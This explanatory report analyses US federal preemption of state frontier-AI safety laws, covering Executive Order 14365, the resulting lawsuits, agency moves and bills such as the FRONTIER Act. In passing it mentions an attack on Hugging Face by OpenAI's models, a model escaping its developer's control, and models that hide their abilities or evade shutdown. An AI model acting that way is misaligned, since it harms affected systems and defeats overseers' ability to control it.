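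Congress could set a floor, imposing the same federal duty but letting states add to it. The audit rule would survive, and the developer would have to obey both laws. Developers in states with no AI law would have to meet the federal minimum. But if federal law classified the results of certain hacking tests, the auditor could not publish them, and a court would probably block the state's requirement to do so because it conflicted with federal law.

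A moratorium with no federal standard would stop the state from enforcing its audit rule, so the developer could release the model without testing it. The state could enforce the rule again once the moratorium expired, but that would be too late for any model whose weights the developer had already published.

A moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties on developers might also be unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster notes an argument based on the "anti-commandeering" doctrine, which prevents Congress from giving orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, and explained that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties, not states. Supporters of a moratorium could reply that it gives developers a federal right to operate free of state AI rules.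 That reply would be more convincing if the statute also imposed duties on developers.

### The two attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety standard. Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain, so senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to negotiate a shorter ban, then gave up and proposed removing it from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

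The margin makes opposition to preemption look broader than it was. By the time of the vote the moratorium was clearly going to fail, and even its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that senators would not accept a long ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, but weak evidence on whether they would accept a federal standard that overrode those laws.

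House Republican leaders then proposed adding a form of moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Morrison Foerster thought the idea was unlikely to succeed after the Senate's vote. Congress passed the bill in December without the moratorium.

### The order of December 2025

Trump had meanwhile prepared an executive order on state AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster, the White House delayed it after a draft appeared in the press and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025.

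The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Trump told his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and a state government's own use of AI. Frontier safety is not on that list, though the advisers could add other topics. The exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

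An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Trump instead told several agencies to use their existing powers. ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws would remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened.

### What the lawsuits have produced

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to S&P Global, the Justice Department established it in a memo of 9 January 2026. The task force's first target was Colorado, the only state whose law the order names. Its 2024 law required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as lending and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

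Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. This isn't a preemption argument, and it would not work against California's SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination.

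Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law with all sides' agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the pause also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. By mid-November, xAI had not filed its request, and the court had not ruled on either version of the law.

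The administration thus got a weaker law in Colorado without winning a case. Davis Wright Tremaine had predicted that the order's most immediate effect might be an "enforcement chill". But the lawsuit may have contributed little to the outcome. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the parties asked for the pause partly because the legislature might rewrite the law anyway.

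The Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Minnesota bans AI tools that produce realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mostly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

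No court is known to have struck down a state frontier-safety law, and none of these lawsuits challenges one. The closest case is xAI's suit over a different California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

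If someone sues over SB 53, the First Amendment is probably a better basis than preemption. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions on catastrophic risk, a contested subject. California would answer that a company's tests and safeguards are facts about its product. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects states to find it easier to defend rules on testing and documentation than rules on what a model may say.

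### What the agencies have produced

Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. Several other steps depend on the list, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, written in the spring, says Commerce had published neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which gives an overview of the year's main federal moves, mentions no list as late as 29 November.

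If Commerce withholds money, the states will almost certainly sue. Morrison Foerster sets out the Supreme Court's limits on conditions attached to federal funding. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state's drinking age was below 21, because the condition was related to safe travel and the sum was too small to be coercive. In 2012 it barred Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money, calling the threat a "gun to the head". Frontier safety is much less related to broadband than drinking is to road deaths. The order addresses this objection by directing Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks. Commerce would also need to show that Congress had authorized it to add the condition. Appeals courts disagreed about a similar question in Trump's first term, when the Justice Department withheld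 police grants from cities that would not help with immigration enforcement.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. Its 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list. The FCC's authority is also doubtful, because it regulates telecommunications, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks AI fits better among the "information services" outside its power. The FCC's chairman has suggested using a statute that stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services, but a duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to prevent anyone from offering those services.

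The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has got furthest, although it missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast quotes the proposal as describing a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The proposal's theory is that a state forces a company to deceive consumers if it makes the company alter a model's truthful answers. Colorado had repealed the rules in question before the vote (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. Davis Wright Tremaine agrees that a policy statement would not preempt state law, but warns that the FTC could use one as a basis for investigating companies. A company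 might then face a federal investigation for complying with state law.

The order has done little to discourage states from passing frontier AI laws. New York finished the RAISE Act three months after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed the country's first audit requirement for frontier AI three months after that. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

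### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its proposal to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has no legal force. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, prepared the four-page document, which makes 27 recommendations in seven policy areas (Digital Health Insights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists child safety, free speech and workforce training among the framework's priorities, and notes its warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability.

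The framework's main recommendation affecting frontier developers is that Congress preempt state laws that regulate AI development, as Alston & Bird report. Existing federal agencies would provide oversight, but none has a mandate over frontier safety. Unless Congress added one, the framework would have much the same effect on state frontier laws as the 2025 moratorium would have had, but with no end date. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

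Members of Congress have used the idea but not the whole plan. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", together with federal duties for large developers, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### How far the state frontier laws conflict

The most common argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of inconsistent rules. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not appear to conflict in the strict sense that obeying one means breaking another. They share their thresholds and their definition of an incident, so a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. Illinois' audits and New York's ownership filings add work, but they don't make it harder to comply with the other states'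 laws.

The extra work also falls on companies that can afford it. Most of the duties in these laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although Trump's order emphasises the burden on start-ups. For a company of that size, sending one incident report to three states is a minor inconvenience that may require a few more lawyers.

Differences in interpretation could cause more trouble. California's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not need to be reported. From January, officials in New York and Illinois will apply the same definition, and they may read it differently. A cautious developer could still report every doubtful case to all three states, but it might then disclose more than the law requires. New York's new office can also write its own rules, and other states may not copy California at all. It is therefore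 more plausible that state frontier laws will become a patchwork than that they are one now.

Outside frontier safety, states have passed very different rules on chatbots, fake images, hiring and training data, and some of these affect what a model says or produces. One state could require a hiring tool to correct for racial disparities while another forbade it. A company could run a different version in each state, but that would be expensive, and a small company might stop selling in one of them. A federal override limited to frontier safety would leave these differences in place.

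### The reach of a large state

Trump also objects that without a federal standard, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (quoted by Morrison Foerster). This partly conflicts with the patchwork argument, because if every developer follows the strictest state's law nationwide, the country has one rule rather than fifty. The objection would then be that California legislators wrote that rule, and people in Texas and Ohio cannot vote them out.

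The objection is fair, and it gets stronger the more a state law changes what developers release. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if California required official approval before release, a few officials in Sacramento could delay a model for every American. SB 53 requires no such approval. A user in Ohio loses nothing when a developer publishes a safety report for California, and may benefit from reading it. The imagined audit rule falls in between, because a slow auditor could hold up a release nationwide.

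National security is probably the best reason for federal control. The NSA and CAISI can test models with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and intelligence agencies know which foreign governments are trying to steal model weights. A state emergency office has none of this information. A state might also force a developer to reveal something useful to an attacker, although SB 53 reduces that risk by allowing redactions and keeping incident reports confidential.

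But this is mainly an argument for giving federal experts more authority. State frontier laws don't require state officials to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and removing those laws would not give the NSA or CAISI any power to demand a model.

### What the country would lose

Preempting state AI laws without a federal substitute would remove the only binding rules written specifically for frontier safety. Developers could stop publishing safety frameworks, and a company whose unreleased model escaped its control would have no specific legal duty to report the escape to any government.

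Supporters of state laws also value them as experiments. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Within eight months of California's SB 53 taking effect, legislators learned that its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Illinois will test audits, and New York will test an office that can write rules. If Congress had copied California's definition in 2025 into a federal law that states could not exceed, only Congress could now correct it.

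These experiments have limits. California keeps its incident reports secret, so other states can learn only part of what it has learned. Brandeis also assumed that a failed experiment would mostly hurt the state that tried it. But if a state's weak law allows a dangerous model to be released, the damage will spread to other states.

Another worry is that preemption would reduce the pressure on Congress to pass its own AI law. A developer facing several state laws may accept some federal duties in exchange for uniform rules. If Congress overrides the states first, the developer has what it wanted and can oppose any later bill. This reasoning is sensible, but state laws don't always lead Congress to act. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when hackers steal their personal data. By 2018 every state had such a law, and Congress has still not passed a general federal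 version. The same history weakens the patchwork argument, since companies have operated under fifty breach laws, though at some cost.

Uniform federal rules are a reasonable goal, but the case for displacing state frontier AI laws before those rules exist is weak. The state laws barely conflict and cover few companies, and nothing federal would replace them. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would be easier to justify if it required at least as much as the states do now and expired after a few years, so that Congress had to revisit the issue.

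A federal floor would keep stronger state laws in place, but it would not give developers uniform rules, and someone would have to decide which state laws are stronger. That is simple when a state only sets a shorter deadline. It is harder when a state requires an outside audit but gives the company longer to report an incident, and judges might spend years deciding whether the state law or the federal one protects people more.

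## What would the bills before Congress change?

Several bills in the House would create the first federal duties specific to frontier AI safety. None has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and the disagreements among them will probably continue in the next Congress.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

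Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The ban would also have covered California's training-data law.

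Safety and consumer groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Haworth exaggerated, because the draft put new duties on frontier developers. But those duties concerned catastrophes, so they were a poor substitute for laws that protect children or consumers.

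Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's provisions on frontier oversight and narrowed its preemption clause. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, welcomed the narrower clause and the audit rules in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, also supported the bill.

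Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, but the July text remains the formal bill until a committee or the House votes to amend it. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. The legislative text is still to come, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

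| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | SAFE AI Act (November outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers |
| **Testing and audit** | Auditing standards and voluntary federal testing | Yearly audit; the largest developers also get an assessment at least every six months | Outside checks on developers' work |
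| **Incidents** | Framework must explain how the developer responds | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Reporting required |
| **Enforcement** | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce can suspend a model | Civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model |
| **State law** | Three-year ban on laws aimed at model development | Permanent ban on state rules about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further |

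### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computation threshold as the state laws but measures a company's size differently. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that had spent $1 billion on a model and earned only $60 million would count as large under the bill, but California would treat it as a small developer with few duties. Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much it earns.

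A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is a weakness because distillation and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring its developer under the law.

The bill would fix the main problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's law, because it drops the requirement that loss of control or stolen weights result in death or injury. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the attack would be hard to describe as anything else.

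The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could rule out the vague promises that the state laws allow. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be obsolete. But the rules would then depend heavily on who writes them. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation. An administration opposed to regulation could set minimums that every company already meets.

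### How an audit would run

Each large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor under the same independence rules as in Illinois, including the ban on paying by results. It would also have the same 30 days to publish a redacted report. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer could protect secrets by making auditors work on its premises and forbidding them to take notes. Because the bill requires companies to comply with their frameworks, the Attorney General could use a bad report as evidence in a lawsuit.

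Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. If this assessor delivered a critical report on 1 March 2029, the company and the Under Secretary would receive it at the same time. The company would have to tell the assessor by 15 March how it planned to respond. Within a week of hearing from the company, the assessor would give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March the company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

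The bill doesn't clearly require the company to fix the problem. The company can be fined for missing a deadline, withholding records or misleading the Under Secretary, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment. But if the assessor calls the company's plan inadequate, the bill doesn't explicitly let officials impose a better one unless the danger is imminent. If it is, the assessor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model. If the weakness is serious but not yet an emergency, the pressure on the company would come mainly from bad publicity.

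The standard the assessor applies is also hard to use. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, but would fail if the chance were 10%, an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell these cases apart with confidence. The standard also allows more danger from a more useful model, and it doesn't account for whether the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk.

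A company that chooses and pays its assessor may look for a lenient one. The bill explicitly bans paying the yearly auditors by results, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for assessors to the Under Secretary. Assessors do have a good reason to be strict, because an assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

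The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed assessors, because the bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, though, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. Fathom, a non-profit that developed this model of verification and supports the bill, says it accepts no donations from corporations.

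These changes would take time. The duty to hire an assessor would start a year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take on the work. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and Commerce used its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the duty could not begin until the end of December 2028.

### Powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. The first order would last up to 45 days. A longer one would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

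This would be a large improvement on how Commerce acted against Anthropic in June. Every order would have to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to prove the case. LawAI cites the June episode as a reason for Congress to act.

But judges would have little role at first. A company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from then to decide. Until the Secretary issues a longer order, no court may review the first one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, so a similar order could begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. The exception might not cover a claim that the Secretary was retaliating against a company for its speech, as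 Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to end improvised orders, but it covers only imminent catastrophic risks. A future Secretary could cite the risk of foreign spies using a model, as Lutnick did in June, argue that this isn't a claim of imminent catastrophe, and use export controls again.

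The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. These companies would have to report incidents and maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

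The department could act much earlier than Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. FindLaw lists ten deaths or $100 million in damage among the triggers. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Another trigger for the department is a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown, even if it has hurt no one.

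The two bills could work well together, since a developer can obey an order to suspend a model only if it has a way to do so. But as written, they might conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Unless Congress adds such a reference to the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could argue that Homeland Security's order is void.

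The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is closer to formal licensing. It would make developers above a computation threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish its risk assessments by the day of release, but it doesn't require an official to approve them first.

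### What would be left of state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' law as targets. States might argue that the word "new" lets laws already in force remain in effect, but the sponsors plainly don't intend that.

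States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer law. California's training-data law would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The state's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since the ban concerns developers' reporting duties rather than what their employees may say. State attorneys general could request the federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

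In most respects the federal duties would be at least as strong as the state duties they replaced. They include New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois' yearly audit, and add an assessment of whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. The fines would also be larger. Because each day would count as a separate violation, a company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

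The bill has two defects that Congress could easily fix. The preemption clause has no expiry date, although the one in the June draft would have lapsed after three years. If the federal rules became outdated, states couldn't respond. The clause also has no delayed start, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the President signed the bill, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework under the new law. Until then, a developer could take down the framework it had published for California without breaking any law.

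The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would avoid both problems by leaving state laws in place. Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants her state to be able to set safeguards.

### Who wants what

Obernolte argues for the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that companies need "clear rules of the road", and his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin says it would reach only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Safety groups disagree less about these duties than about what to concede in exchange for them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption clause, and said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The FRONTIER Act does much better by that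 test than the June draft did.

The FRONTIER Act would give the White House part of the override it requested in March, but would also create a new regulator and limit the President's freedom to restrict models by other means. The SAFE AI Act includes no override.

The large developers took positions on preemption before any of these bills existed. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government, and Google supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed that year's proposed moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard. xAI has sued several states over their AI laws. These positions are an imperfect guide to 2026, because OpenAI has since called for strengthening California's law.

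Companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and favours a single set of national rules. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Carson, the critic of the June draft, helped found that group, so some organised opposition to preemption also has ties to a frontier developer.

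It is hard to tell how much this money affected the outcome in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. A committee can also win a race with advertisements that never mention AI. The spending may have more effect on how incumbents behave, since a member who expects a well-funded opponent has reason to be careful about AI bills. Both sides have applied this kind of pressure. Before the June draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

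### Prospects in the new Congress

Members of both parties want Congress to act. On 16 September, ten House members told their leaders that Congress should treat the recent incidents as "warning shots". The signatories included Obernolte, Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Lieu, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Sponsors of three competing bills therefore agreed on the urgency but had not agreed on a text.

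Committees will be the first obstacle. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, and Beyer sits on Science. If both keep those seats, each committee will include a Democratic sponsor of a different bill, and the two will have to settle whether states can go further than the federal law. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who led the push for a moratorium in 2025, will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take control.

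Any bill will also need Republican votes, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of the 100 senators and Democrats will have fewer. They could try to put AI rules in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the Senate limits what such bills can contain, and safety duties for private companies would probably not qualify. Attaching the rules to the annual defence bill would make them harder to vote down, though that bill also needs 60 votes to advance.

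Trump could then veto the result. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He would have little reason to sign a bill that left state laws alone, since he has asked Congress to displace them. The FRONTIER Act's approach is therefore more likely to become law than the SAFE AI Act's, even with Democrats in charge of both chambers. An obvious compromise would keep the FRONTIER Act's duties and its narrow override of state laws, but delay the start of that override and give it an expiry date.

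## Is light-touch regulation the better policy?

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing law, voluntary standards and market pressure, with few or no duties specific to AI. Its supporters disagree about how much regulation is needed. *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee by a fellow of the free-market R Street Institute, asks Congress to override state rules on frontier models but accepts that new federal rules might include transparency requirements. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, would rather leave safety to companies and the courts. An argument that works well against requiring government approval of models may be weak against requiring developers to publish test results.

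### Writing rules too early

Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" without new AI regulation in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). Lyons (2026) gives a more specific reason to hold back in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Regulators can measure a drug's risks in trials because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and even its developer can't predict every failure. Lyons concludes that an official safety certificate would mostly give people false confidence.

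That is a good argument against certificates, but a test can reveal a danger without proving that there are no others. Lyons praises Anthropic for holding back its first Mythos model, which the company did because of its own tests. A rule could require developers to run such tests and report the results without requiring anyone to declare a model safe.

Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argues that the main obstacle to making a terrible weapon is getting the materials, and that developers increasingly prevent misuse with filters and monitoring outside the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that computation thresholds may need very frequent updates and predict risk poorly, because they ignore how widely people use a model. It still considers computation perhaps the most attractive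 cost-based measure, as long as lawmakers don't use it alone.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding much of this problem by regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. A rule that requires a company to manage its severe risks can cover filters, internal use and methods nobody has invented yet. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by counting what a company spends on AI.

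Delaying regulation also carries risks. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, but they also point out that experts often notice exponential trends too late. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. Waiting in order to learn more about AI is useful only if the government does learn more, and it will learn more if developers have to report what they find.

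### What compliance costs

Lyons also argues that the cost of getting approval protects incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford it but a start-up may not be able to, which could explain why OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Thierer makes a similar case on behalf of "Little Tech".

Few estimates exist of what frontier AI rules cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) starts with the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. The department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said this was far too low. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, the same method gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first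 year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and the early New York bill required outside audits that the final act doesn't. But even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is tiny beside a frontier developer's budget. At $400 an hour, about four times what California's economists assumed for a lawyer in a study of privacy rules, that time would cost $1.1 million. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.1 million every 18 minutes. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same six months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training a current frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion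 to $3 billion by late 2027.

The argument that regulation favors incumbents has little force against these state laws. A company just over their $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on compliance. The laws cover few start-ups, because a training run large enough to count costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. New York also exempts universities' academic research, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

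*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much larger estimate from Europe, that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. The estimate dates from 2021, when the draft act was mainly about "high-risk" uses such as hiring tools. It can't sensibly be applied to a frontier model, because the amount of reporting required doesn't double when a company doubles its spending on chips.

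Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than paperwork would. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. If a new model would have raised that by 5%, a figure used only for illustration, a one-month delay would cost about $190 million in lost revenue, some 170 times the highest estimate of paperwork costs. Developers might therefore accept a reporting law and still fight a slow approval process.

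### Evidence from other industries

Research on other industries also suggests that the type of rule matters. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half after Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked. Later economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, because drug innovation had also slowed in other countries. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues reported in 2022 that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and had halved the number of new apps. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that after the law took effect, websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than to drop Google, which made the market more concentrated.

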